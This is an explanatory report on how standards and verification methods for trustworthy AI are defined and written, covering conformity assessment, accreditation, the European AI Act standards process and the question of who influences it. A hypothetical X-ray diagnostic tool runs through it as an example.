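# Standards and verification methods for trustworthy AI: how they are made, and how declared performance compares with independent measurement

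## What does it mean to verify an AI system?

Verifying an artificial intelligence (AI) system means checking, with evidence, that a stated requirement or claim about it holds. Verification is part of conformity assessment, which covers every procedure for showing that a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. This field is much older than AI and developed around manufactured goods. Much of it relies on standards, which are published documents in which a recognised body sets out agreed requirements, methods or vocabulary for repeated use. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish the basic definitions. The US government groups testing, evaluation, verification and validation together as TEVV.

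Suppose a company offers a hospital a tool that looks for a lung disease in chest X-rays, and advertises it as 95% accurate. Nobody can check that claim until the company says which patients, which reference diagnosis and which kinds of error the figure is based on. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022) defines accuracy as closeness to "the true values or the values accepted as being true", and for an X-ray the accepted value may be only the majority opinion of a few radiologists. Someone has to choose that reference before anyone can calculate a percentage. The figure also depends on the mix of patients. If 5 in every 100 X-rays show the disease, a tool that always answers "healthy" is 95% accurate even though it misses every case.

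### Verification and validation

Once the claim is precise, the hospital needs evidence for both verification and validation. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), which sets out the field's basic vocabulary, defines verification as "confirmation of truthfulness" and validation as "confirmation of plausibility for a specific intended use". Both require objective evidence. The main difference is that verification suits claims about results already obtained, while validation suits claims about a future use. For example, a checker can verify that the tool correctly labelled 950 of 1,000 archived X-rays, but evidence can at most make it plausible that the tool will do as well next winter on this hospital's scanners and patients.

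The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes verification from validation slightly differently. Its *Outline* (2025), a plan for a standard on AI testing, follows ISO 9000, an older quality management standard. In that usage, verification compares a system with its specification, and validation compares it with what its users need. If a specification leaves out children, a tool that meets it passes verification even when the buyer is a children's hospital. In both usages, validation depends on knowing the setting.

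That makes validation hard for any one party to do alone. NIST observes that a developer understands its model deeply but rarely knows how resellers, service providers and end users will use it. The end user knows the setting but lacks that technical understanding. In the hospital's case, the company has never seen the patients, and the hospital has probably never seen the training data.

Both kinds of check also need a pass mark, which general AI standards do not set. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, argue that they cannot, because a miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports diagnosis. General standards can specify families of test methods and the records a provider must keep, but Bisconti and Galisai would leave the thresholds to sector "profiles". A clinical profile might set a minimum sensitivity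 (the share of sick patients whom the tool flags) and a minimum specificity (the share of healthy patients whom it clears), for stated rates of disease.

Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, describe the whole sequence as five layers. Laws require a property such as fairness, standards turn it into specific requirements, assessment procedures specify how to check each requirement, tools and metrics are used to carry out the check, and certification records the outcome. Their examples of assessment procedures include ISO/IEC TS 4213, which covers ways to measure how well a machine learning system classifies things. A laboratory could use such methods to report a sound figure for the X-ray tool. Without a clinical profile, the hospital or its regulator would have to decide separately whether that figure is good enough for the ward.

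### Testing a product, auditing an organisation

In NIST's scheme, evaluation is the broad term, and verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals. Testing is only one method of evaluation, though people often use the word for all of these. It means determining a measurable characteristic by a strictly specified, repeatable procedure, such as scoring a system's answers to a fixed dataset. An evaluator can also interview users, which helps with qualities that are hard to score, such as whether radiologists understand a tool's warnings.

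An audit is a systematic examination of evidence against criteria that the auditor fixes beforehand. It may include a test of the product, but often does not, because it examines a management system, which is the way an organisation runs its processes. ISO/IEC 42001 is the best-known management system standard for AI. An auditor working to that standard examines how the company assesses risks, assigns responsibility and keeps records, and may never run the tool on an X-ray. A good result is evidence about how the company works, but it neither supports nor undermines the 95% figure.

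The phrase "ISO certified" obscures what has been certified. As Larrimer points out in the trade publication *The Auditor*, a company is never "ISO certified", though its management system may be certified to a particular standard such as ISO 9001. A buyer who sees a certificate should therefore check which standard it names and whether it covers the product or the organisation.

AI also limits what either activity can deliver. According to NIST, formal verification (a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) is not generally achievable for large models, and many evaluation results will show likelihoods rather than certainties. Engineers usually manage complexity by checking parts separately and then checking how they fit together, but that works badly when a model's effect on the other parts is hard to predict. If the company updates the model or the hospital buys new scanners,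 earlier results no longer describe the system in use. Keeping a statement of conformity valid takes repeated checks, which ISO/IEC call "surveillance".

### Who does the checking

The vocabulary sorts checkers by their relation to the thing under assessment.

| Type of assessment | Who that would be for the X-ray tool | Name of the resulting statement |
|---|---|---|
| First-party | The company, or a consultant whom it controls | Declaration |
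| Second-party | The hospital, or a body that buys or speaks for users | No set term |
| Third-party | A body independent of the company and with no interest as a user | Certification |

An outside consultant who audits the company on its behalf and under its control still performs a first-party assessment. The hospital's own trial of the tool is a second-party assessment, however rigorous it is. ISO/IEC even give regulators that enforce consumer protection law as an example of second parties, because these regulators represent users.

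Under these definitions, an assessor is independent if it is free from another organisation's control or authority. Impartiality, by contrast, means objectivity about the outcome, which a conflict of interest can damage. A laboratory paid by the company can be independent and still have a reason to keep its client happy.

The X-ray company's 95% is declared performance, a result that a developer or seller states for its own system. Independently measured performance is a result obtained by a party with no stake in the system, under conditions that party chose. A third-party laboratory that reruns the company's test on the same images can verify the company's arithmetic, but its measurement is not independent in this sense, because the company chose the test and the images.

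ISO/IEC note that none of these statements is a legal guarantee in itself. However, a law can give a standard legal force, as EU law does through the "presumption of conformity".

### The accreditation chain

A hospital that receives a third-party certificate has to decide whether to trust the third party. Accreditation exists to help with that decision. It is a formal third-party statement that a laboratory, inspector or certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in specific activities. Accreditation to certify management systems, for example, is no evidence of skill in measuring diagnostic accuracy.

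The chain has several links:

- The provider, here the X-ray company, submits its product or its management system for assessment.
- A testing laboratory or a certifier does the assessment. Each kind of assessor has its own standard to meet: ISO/IEC 17025 for laboratories, 17021-1 for certifiers of management systems and 17065 for certifiers of products.
- An accreditation body assesses the laboratory or certifier against that standard. The United Kingdom's is UKAS; UKAS's *Certification Body Accreditation* presents the service as a demonstration to the market that certifiers are technically competent.
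- Accreditation bodies have a rulebook too. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 17011*, from an American accreditation body, describes it as covering competence, consistent operation and impartiality.
- At the top, accreditation bodies recognise one another through an international arrangement.

Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI, 2026) is at the top of the accreditation chain. It began work on 1 January 2026 and combined two older organisations, ILAC for laboratory accreditation and IAF for the accreditation of certifiers. Under its Multilateral Recognition Arrangement, accreditation bodies treat each other's programmes as equivalent, so a certificate or test report from one country can be accepted in another without a second assessment. Individual laboratories and certifiers cannot be direct members of Global ACI.

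A company can also stay outside the chain and still claim to meet an ISO standard. Larrimer warns that such a claim does not mean that anyone has verified it by internationally accepted rules. ISO directs buyers who want to check a claim to CertSearch, a database that pools records from accreditation and certification bodies, or to the bodies themselves.

The weakest part of AI verification is probably the test, not the paperwork. Verification works when two competent laboratories can apply the same method and get consistent results. Bisconti and Galisai explain that AI undermines this assumption because the same model, given the same inputs under nominally identical settings, can produce different outputs from one run to the next. Accreditation can show that a laboratory follows a method carefully, but it cannot make up for a missing or immature method.

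### What "trustworthy" means in a standard

Accuracy is only one of the properties a hospital would want to know about, and standards writers group these properties under the name "trustworthiness". ISO/IEC TS 5723, the technical specification quoted above, defines it as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". The definition applies to information technology in general, and to organisations and data as well as products.

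The expectations in that definition belong to stakeholders, who may want different things. A radiologist may care most about missed cases, and a patient about who sees the images. ISO/IEC therefore let the relevant characteristics vary with the sector, the product and the technology. The definition also requires that meeting these expectations be "verifiable", which includes being measurable and demonstrable by objective evidence. A tool that performs very well but that outsiders cannot check is not trustworthy in this sense, though people might call it trustworthy in everyday usage.

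The specification gives fifteen characteristics as examples, among them accountability, privacy, reliability and safety. Those that come up most often for AI are these:

- Accuracy is the closeness of results to true or accepted values.
- Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance "under a variety of circumstances". The AI vocabulary from which ISO/IEC took the definition had "any" circumstances, which no test could ever establish.
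- Security is resistance to intentional, unauthorised acts designed to cause harm or damage to a system.
- Transparency, for information, is its open, comprehensive, accessible, clear and understandable presentation.
- Fairness is missing from the fifteen, though most AI frameworks include it. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, start from the ISO/IEC definition of trustworthiness and add fairness as one of eight dimensions. They describe it as a matter of unequal performance or harm across groups and contexts.

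Some of these properties are harder to verify than others. Accuracy can be expressed as a number once everyone accepts the reference values. Judging transparency depends on who has to understand the information, and judging fairness depends on which groups the evaluator compares. Raza and colleagues report a separate result for each dimension because a system with poor safety could still get a good average by performing well on the others. The X-ray company's 95% has a similar problem, because a tool can score 95% overall and still do much worse on women or on images from an older scanner.

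### The organisations involved

The bodies below supply standards and methods, and some of them also test the most capable AI models. Testing the hospital's tool would ordinarily be the job of the company, the hospital, medical regulators and commercial laboratories or certifiers, not these bodies.

Four of the organisations mainly write standards. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 is the ISO and IEC subcommittee that develops AI standards that apply across sectors, and countries take part through national bodies. CEN and CENELEC, two of the three recognised European standards organisations, set up its European counterpart, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, in June 2021. According to the European Commission, JTC 21's work includes the standards meant to help providers of high-risk AI systems comply with the EU's AI Act. ETSI, the third European organisation, began in telecommunications. IEEE, a professional association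 of engineers, publishes its own standards. Agarwal and Nene cite one on measurable levels of transparency for autonomous systems and another on testing the robustness of image recognition services.

NIST proposes text for formal standards and also tests AI systems. Under its "zero drafts" project, it prepares thorough first drafts with public input and hands them to standards organisations, which may change them. For its planned draft on AI testing, NIST expects to have no more influence over the final text than a typical contributor. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a programme that grades models in selected areas on data that NIST provides exclusively for that purpose. NIST also accredits laboratories through a programme called NVLAP.

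The US government's centre for AI testing and standards is part of NIST. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the government adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) gives the new name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The centre evaluates advanced models and drafts guidance for other evaluators. NIST opened one such draft for comment in November with *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026); "uplift" means how much a system adds to what people could do without it.

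The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, mainly tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, sometimes before release. It also publishes methods and tools that others can use, but it does not issue formal standards.

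## How is an AI standard written?

Committees of experts write formal standards, and national standards bodies, each representing one country, vote on them. Germany's body, for example, is DIN. At ISO and IEC, these bodies decide which projects to start and which texts to publish. In Europe, the European Commission can request a standard and later judges whether the finished text is fit to support EU law. In the United States, NIST writes zero drafts that are meant to feed into the international process.

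### The international route

ISO and IEC follow a joint rulebook, the ISO/IEC Directives. Under its rules, an AI standard normally goes through these stages:

- Proposal: the member countries of SC 42, the AI subcommittee, vote on whether to start the project. Enough of them must also promise experts to work on it.
- Working draft: a working group of those experts writes the text. They take part as individuals and need not follow a national line.
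- Committee draft: national bodies comment, and the working group answers the comments. This can take several rounds.
- Draft International Standard: national bodies vote over about three months. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from the subcommittee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
- Publication: a draft that passes and needs no technical changes can go straight to publication. Otherwise the national bodies vote again on a final draft, which they can only accept or reject.

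SC 42 had projects at several of these stages in February 2026, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce. Members were voting on whether to start a standard for assessing the "functional correctness" of an AI system, a subject close to the X-ray company's 95% claim. A framework for designing conformity assessment schemes had passed as a committee draft, with comments. Guidance on human oversight was in a late ballot and was still unfinished in July. By then, SC 42 had published 44 standards and was developing 48 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities.

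The committees aim for consensus, which ISO and IEC define as general agreement in which no important interest keeps up its opposition on a substantial issue, after the committee has tried to take every view into account and reconcile the conflicts. Consensus does not require unanimity, so one company that dislikes a clause cannot block the text, but the committee has to consider its objection. The chair has to judge whether the opposition is important enough to hold up the work.

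SC 42 also publishes technical reports, which give information and contain no requirements, and technical specifications, which can contain requirements but need a less demanding approval than a full standard. Technical specifications suit subjects that are still changing, and much of SC 42's work on testing takes this form. ETUC's November 2025 edition lists technical specifications on verification and validation, judging the output of text generators, and red teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

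### "Shall", "should" and "may"

Standards writers give a few ordinary verbs fixed meanings. "Shall" marks a requirement, which anyone claiming to meet the standard must fulfil. "Should" marks a recommendation, which a company can choose not to follow and still conform. "May" gives permission, and "can" expresses possibility. Suppose that under a standard the X-ray company "shall" report its miss rate separately for women and men. A certifier would then have to refuse the company if it gave only an overall figure. If the word were "should", the certifier could not refuse on that ground.

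The European draft on risk management, prEN 18228, changes the AI Act's wording for this reason. ("prEN" marks a draft European standard and "EN" a finished one.) The Act says an AI system "may" adapt after deployment. The draft's definition, part of which appears in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, uses "can" instead, presumably because "may" would have read as permission to adapt.

A requirement worded with "shall" can still leave a lot undecided. The same draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify what level of risk is acceptable. Where a provision appears also matters, because an annex marked "informative" adds no requirements. The sample in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that the draft of EN 18286, the European standard on quality management, puts its procedures for consulting people about fundamental rights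 in an informative annex.

Committees can use these verbs to settle disputes, since members who would reject a requirement will sometimes accept a recommendation. They have less freedom when a standard supports a law. Smith writes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a newsletter article on that draft, that such a standard cannot leave arbitrary decisions to the provider. In Smith's example, it cannot let a provider select from a list of controls, as ISO/IEC 42001 does.

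### The European route

The European standards that matter most for AI law begin with a request from the European Commission, which names the subjects and sets a deadline. They are called harmonised standards, which are standards that CEN or CENELEC adopts at the Commission's request to help apply an EU law. The standards requested for the AI Act cover high-risk systems, such as tools for hiring or law enforcement.

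JTC 21 divides the drafting among working groups. Experts comment on a text, its editor proposes an answer to each comment, and anyone dissatisfied with an answer can file a "reconsideration request". The schedule can be tight. ETUC reported that experts could file requests on the accuracy and robustness draft until 27 January 2026, and that the group reviewed them on 28 and 30 January.

The draft goes to the Commission for a preview, and then to public enquiry. Each national body collects comments in its own country and has 12 weeks to vote. Partner and liaison organisations, of which Smith counted 17 in JTC 21, can also comment. CEN and CENELEC count the votes by the number of national members in favour and by population, and a draft must pass both counts.

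Once the committee has dealt with the comments, the national bodies vote formally on the final text. If they approve it, CEN and CENELEC members must adopt it unchanged as a national standard. The members come from 34 countries, including non-EU countries such as the United Kingdom and Türkiye.

A harmonised standard then needs one more approval, from the European Commission. Its Annex ZA matches its clauses to the articles of the law. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, after publication, the Commission reviews whether the standard accurately reflects those articles. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption of conformity applies only after this citation. The Commission has no vote in the committee, but it writes the request, previews the drafts and can withhold citation, so a committee that ignored its views would risk producing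 a standard with no legal effect.

### How European and international work connect

ISO and CEN have coordinated their work since 1991 under the Vienna Agreement, and IEC and CENELEC have a similar arrangement. One side leads a project, both sides vote on the same text in parallel, and the result becomes an international and a European standard at once. JTC 21 and SC 42 are using this method for ISO/IEC 24970, on how AI systems should keep logs, with SC 42 leading. The ballot was due to open on 18 November 2025, and the European enquiry ran until 10 February 2026.

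CEN and CENELEC can also adopt an existing international standard. They sent ISO/IEC 42001 to enquiry for adoption in the same winter. They do not intend it to support the AI Act, because a separate European standard, EN 18286, has that role.

Sharing the work saves effort and lets a company use one document in many markets, but it also gives countries outside Europe a say over a text that has to match EU law. In 2024 JTC 21 declined to develop two of the key standards for the Act jointly with ISO/IEC, as ETUC's September 2024 edition reported. The European risk management draft shows why an international text can fit EU law poorly. It covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and expressly excludes managing the risks that organisations themselves face. Developing separate European standards means that companies already working to ISO/IEC 42001 have a second standard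 to read. The draft of EN 18286 includes an annex that maps its clauses to those of the international standard, which is meant to reduce that burden.

### NIST's zero drafts

NIST's Zero Drafts project adds a stage before the international route begins. The agency started it in March 2025, after stakeholders had repeatedly said that AI standards take too long to write and need expertise from many people who do not normally take part. These two problems are hard to solve together. NIST asks for suggestions on topics, publishes a concept paper on each one it selects, turns the responses into a draft and revises it in further rounds. Anyone can comment by email, and submissions become part of the public record. JTC 21's unfinished projects, by contrast, are confidential, and outsiders have to ask their national standards body for details.

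NIST chose TEVV and public documentation for AI models and datasets as the pilot's two topics. It set aside a map of AI terminology and measures against the risks of synthetic content, but may return to both.

The TEVV outline, published in July 2025, proposes a framework to help an organisation define its objectives, derive requirements from them and choose suitable ways to check those requirements. Specific test methods would appear only in an appendix, because NIST considers the field too fast-moving to standardise them. A laboratory could use the resulting standard to plan its assessment of the X-ray tool, but would need another source for the procedure that produces the accuracy figure. NIST took comments for the first full draft until 12 September 2025. On 30 July 2026, its project page still had only the outline.

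Work on documentation has gone further. In July 2026, NIST released an initial public draft with templates for describing datasets and models in a consistent, comparable way. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026), NIST thinks the templates could be most useful to organisations that lack the resources to build their own. Comments closed on 16 September, and NIST has said the next revision may be the last.

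When the TEVV text is ready, it will go to INCITS/AI, the private committee that represents the United States in SC 42. INCITS/AI would then have to propose it as a new project, and SC 42's members would have to accept it. The text would still have to pass every international vote, so the pilot will save time only if the early consultation reduces later disagreement. Whether it will is not yet known, because almost 17 months after the pilot began, NIST was still revising or preparing both texts.

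### EN 18286 from request to citation

EN 18286 is the first standard to complete the European standardisation process for the AI Act. It sets requirements for the quality management systems of organisations that provide high-risk AI. Smith notes that "quality" here means compliance with the Act, which surprises people used to ordinary quality management.

The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The final AI Act was not published until July 2024, so for more than a year the committee was preparing standards for a law that could still change. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, might have served as a basis, but in May 2024 the Commission's AI Office indicated that the standard was not fully aligned with the Act. JTC 21's proposal for a separate European standard was approved in October 2024.

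The April 2025 deadline passed without any of the requested standards. In June 2025 the Commission replaced its request with a revised one based on the final Act. The European Parliament's regularly updated briefing *AI Act* (2025) records that the new deadline, August 2025, was also missed.

The experts in the working group agreed unanimously on a draft on 14 October 2025, but the national bodies rejected it in the enquiry that ran from 30 October to 22 January 2026. The draft fell short on both the number of members in favour and the population count, and it drew 1,288 comments.

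The editor prepared answers to the comments, and the committee scheduled a five-day meeting in London in early March to go through the disputed ones. After a review of how well the text fitted the law, the national bodies held a formal vote, which closed on 11 June. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, the standard was approved on 12 July 2026 and cited in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026.

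The process took about three years and five months from first request to citation. The public stages took less than one year of that, even with a failed vote. Most of the time passed before the national bodies had a draft to vote on.

### Why the work ran late

The original timetable was probably unrealistic. EN 18286, the quickest of the new European texts, took 21 months from project approval to final approval. At that pace, a project that started on the day the final Act was published would have finished in April 2026, a year after the Commission's first deadline.

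The subject matter made the standards harder to write. Smith points out that the Commission was asking for standards in areas with no established state of the art, so the committee could not simply write down what good companies already did. According to slides on the work in a Council of the EU document, many of the experts who joined were also new to drafting standards. The slides present the time that consensus takes as necessary for good standards.

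Workload was also a problem. ETUC's April 2025 edition mentions that JTC 21 had a health and safety paper with advice for experts on coping with stress. At the committee's Copenhagen meeting that November, the Commission pressed for the "long-overdue" standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

Standards for other EU laws are often late too, though the AI Act depends on an unusually large set of new ones. Smith gives the example of cybersecurity rules for radio equipment, where manufacturers had no harmonised standard to rely on until 2025 and nearly all of them had to plan for costly outside assessment. The revision of a European cement standard has been under way for more than a decade.

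### The October 2025 shortcut

In autumn 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee all their standards work, intervened. On 30 September they put new AI projects on hold unless these served the Commission's request. At a meeting on 14–16 October they adopted an "exceptional package" for the requested standards, with the aim of having them available by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes its main measures:

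- JTC 21 would set up a small drafting group of experts already active in the work, to finish six of the most delayed drafts.
- A draft that won its enquiry vote could go straight to publication without a formal vote. The committee would deal with the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard.

Leaders of several AI standards projects argued in a letter that handing drafts to handpicked experts broke the organisations' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). The law firm CMS reported in *Speed vs Safety* (2025) that committee members had warned the changes could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

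CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary. They said that the working groups would still receive each draft for information and final comments, and that the enquiry would stay open to all national members and stakeholders. They also said they had consulted the organisations representing consumers, workers and small businesses in European standardisation.

The reply is a better answer to the charge that outsiders would lose access than to the complaint about consensus. Under the usual procedure, a working group decides how to settle the comments on its own draft. It has much less control if it receives a nearly finished text for final comments, however open the later enquiry is.

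Dropping the formal vote is less unusual. ISO and IEC also let a draft skip its last ballot if it needs no technical changes, whereas the European version would allow publication first and corrections afterwards. If the national bodies had narrowly approved EN 18286 in January 2026, the committee could have left the draft's 1,288 comments for a second edition while companies were already applying the first. The draft failed, so the committee could not skip the formal vote and had to work through the comments before it.

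The working groups seem to have kept more influence than the critics feared. The JTC 21 chair wrote an implementation plan that took the experts' concerns into account. In January 2026 the groups were still reviewing reconsideration requests on the trustworthiness drafts, which were among those delayed.

Some of the distrust arises because outsiders can see little of the process. The European Ombudsman noted in an inquiry that the Commission had told a complainant it could not share minutes of JTC 21's meetings widely with the public, for data protection and copyright reasons. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

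### What is still unfinished

The shortcut has not produced the full set of standards. The European Parliament's briefing of 21 October 2026 listed EN 18286 as the only finished harmonised standard for the Act, with the rest still in development. By then the EU had postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were missing.

The draft on risk management is the most advanced of the main ones remaining. Its European enquiry was due to end in July, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*, and DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists later dates for a German consultation. iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and *prEN 18282* (2026) show that drafts on logging and cybersecurity have also reached national bodies.

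| Draft | Subject | Latest reported stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Enquiry from 7 May 2026; publication forecast for 30 March 2027 | iTeh Standards |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | National circulation, July 2026 | iTeh Standards |
| prEN 18229-2 and 18229-3 | Transparency; human oversight | In development, July 2026 | Portail Qualité |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluating computer vision systems | In development, July 2026 | Portail Qualité |
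| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | National circulation, July 2026 | iTeh Standards |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Working draft, March 2026 | CEN-CENELEC |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | Due to go to the Commission by 15 June 2026 | ETUC |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment framework | In development, July 2026 | Portail Qualité |

The joint standards on logging and on evaluating language systems were also still in development in July.

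The X-ray company's claim is about accuracy, which has no finished harmonised standard. In February 2026, part 2 of the trustworthiness framework covered accuracy and robustness. By July, the Luxembourg data sheet described part 2 as covering transparency, and its list of major JTC 21 projects had no separate entry for accuracy and robustness.

The European process for writing standards has not begun for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for these models and had pointed their developers to a code of practice instead.

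## Who takes part in writing AI standards, and who has influence?

Large companies bring more money and experience to AI standards work than most other participants do. People disagree about whether company employees also make up most of the members of JTC 21, the committee that writes the European standards for the AI Act. There is no public list of the members and their employers.

### Getting a seat

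Most experts join JTC 21 through a national standards body. If the X-ray company were German, one of its engineers would apply to DIN to join the national committee on AI and usually pay a fee. That committee can nominate the engineer to a JTC 21 working group, which drafts the standard. The committee also shapes Germany's vote on the finished draft, so membership gives the company two chances to influence the standard.

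A company with branches in several EU countries can do the same in each. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, describes this route in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025). Corporate Europe Observatory is a Brussels group that investigates and campaigns against corporate lobbying.

European organisations can also send experts without going through a country. Four of them, which represent small firms, consumers, the environment and workers, receive EU money to do this. They can join meetings but cannot vote.

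European Commission staff also attend JTC 21, but they do not vote or draft. They explain the law and warn the experts when a draft departs from it. In February 2026 the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its staff were observers and counsellors in JTC 21. Five came from the AI Office unit that supervises the AI Act's implementation.

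Time is probably a bigger burden than the fee. Anyone who wanted to shape EN 18286 had to follow the drafts for 21 months, comment on them and defend the comments in meetings. The committee's plenary meetings are in person and move from country to country. A multinational can make this work part of someone's job, while a ten-person company might lose its only specialist for weeks.

The EU covers some of these costs through StandICT.eu, which funds individual experts, and through grants meant to bring in people from small firms, universities and civil society. CEN and CENELEC (2025) name poor knowledge of the system as one of the biggest barriers, and support better teaching about standards at universities. This may help newcomers find the right committee, but it will not pay for the time they spend on it.

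### What each group brings

Developers know how their systems fail and which tests are practical, and they also contribute draft text. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for a long time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can offer it as the starting point, and will have less to change if the final standard stays close to it.

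Consultancies have seen how a variety of clients work, which is useful in a committee that has to write standards for all of them. But it is hard to know whom a consultant is speaking for. Corporate Europe Observatory found several people each from Deloitte and Ernst & Young. It reports that experts give only their name and country in meetings, and that consultants do not have to declare publicly who pays them.

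Small firms have to apply the standards without a large compliance department. Their representative, Small Business Standards (SBS), has more formal influence than its members' size would suggest. It chairs the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, whose work includes EN 18286. The chair runs the discussion and judges when the group has reached consensus, but cannot dictate the text.

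Public authorities will have to enforce the AI Act, so they have a direct interest in requirements that an inspector can check. The Commission says it has urged them several times to take part, which suggests that too few had. Academics can contribute measurement methods, such as ways to compare a tool's error rates between groups of patients.

Consumer groups and unions speak for people on whom others use AI. The European Commission gave the Ombudsman these details of the four organisations that EU law singles out for support:

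| Organisation | Speaks for | Average yearly EU grants | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBS | Small firms | €1.65 million | Chairs the working group on risk and quality management |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 | Mostly follows the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

The grants cover all of each organisation's standards work, not just AI. An official evaluation found that EU funding offsets most of these organisations' costs, but that they still struggle with the length of the process, the cost of taking part and a shortage of skills, and have difficulty contributing to international standards. The last problem affects Europe too, because ISO and IEC lead some joint projects.

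Other civil society groups take part without this special status. They include 5Rights, which works on children's rights online; Equinet, a network of public equality bodies; and Algorithm Audit, a non-profit that examines algorithms for bias.

### Counting the members of JTC 21

Corporate Europe Observatory searched online, especially on LinkedIn, and found 143 people who said they took part in JTC 21. Of these, 55% represented companies (54 people) or consultancies (24). Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

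More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, most of which had one person on the committee. US companies supplied nearly a quarter, including four each from Microsoft and IBM and two from Amazon. Euronews (2025) put Google's number at three or more, but Corporate Europe Observatory counted two of those as recent rather than current employees. Huawei had four representatives.

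The Commission has given two different accounts of the balance between industry and other participants. In January 2025, it acknowledged in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that industry "still represents the majority of participants", but said it had no official figures. A year later, it told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts, citing a questionnaire that the committee's inclusiveness task group launched on 14 March 2025. The results are on the committee's internal platform, which the public cannot access.

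Both methods have gaps. An online search finds only people who advertise their role, and consultants probably do so more than civil servants because they need clients. The search found 143 people, but the Commission said in January 2025 that JTC 21 had more than 200 registered experts, so the search missed at least 57. If there were exactly 200, including all 143 found, then between 39% and 68% worked for companies and consultancies. The lower figure assumes that none of the missing experts did, and the higher figure assumes that all of them did. The search is good evidence that industry had a large presence, but it doesn't show that industry had a majority.

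The questionnaire went to the members, who presumably described their own interests. The Commission did not tell the Ombudsman how many had answered or how many fell into each category. The label "independents" is also ambiguous, since a self-employed consultant with corporate clients could reasonably choose it. In Corporate Europe Observatory's sample, companies other than consultancies account for only 38% of the members. Both sides could therefore be describing much the same committee and disagreeing mainly about how to classify consultants.

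Neither count shows who attends, who writes the text or whose objections change it. The available evidence on these questions comes mostly from Corporate Europe Observatory's interviews with just over ten people, some of them anonymous. One experienced expert described seeing people from seven countries raise their hands to make similar points, then realising that they all had the same line manager. Dornier had also seen experts from one company defend each other's comments while representing different countries. These few accounts cannot show how common the practice is, but it could mislead a chair who treats support from several countries as a sign of consensus.

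Large companies do not always get the standards they want. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21 when the report came out, told Corporate Europe Observatory that global firms want European standards to stay as close as possible to international ones. But for quality management they got a European standard, EN 18286, instead of the international ISO/IEC 42001. The Commission's power to refuse citation seems to have mattered more in this case than the number of corporate experts.

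A better measure of influence would be whose comments changed the drafts. The editors' answers to comments could show this, but CEN and CENELEC do not let outsiders see working documents.

### Two court judgments

The European Court of Justice has ruled twice that harmonised standards are more than advice, so it matters more who sits on the committees that write them.

*James Elliott Construction* (2016) arose from a building in Dublin whose floors had cracked. The builder blamed the crushed stone under it, which was supposed to meet an Irish standard based on a European harmonised one. The Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret the harmonised standard, given that a private organisation had written it. The Court said it could, because the standard formed part of EU law. It reasoned, among other things, that the Commission starts the drafting process, subjects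 it to "detailed monitoring" and controls whether the resulting standard gains legal effect.

*Public.Resource.Org* (2024) was about who may read the standards. Two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of four of them, mostly on toy safety, and the Commission had refused. The Court found an "overriding public interest" in disclosure, so it overturned a 2021 judgment that had upheld the refusal (Euronews, 2024). If a company can show it complies with a law by following a standard, people need to be able to read that standard to know what the law requires.

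The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law, but holds that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited in the Official Journal. On that reading, anyone has been able to request EN 18286 from the Commission since October 2026, but the judgment does not yet give people access to the draft on risk management outside its public enquiry.

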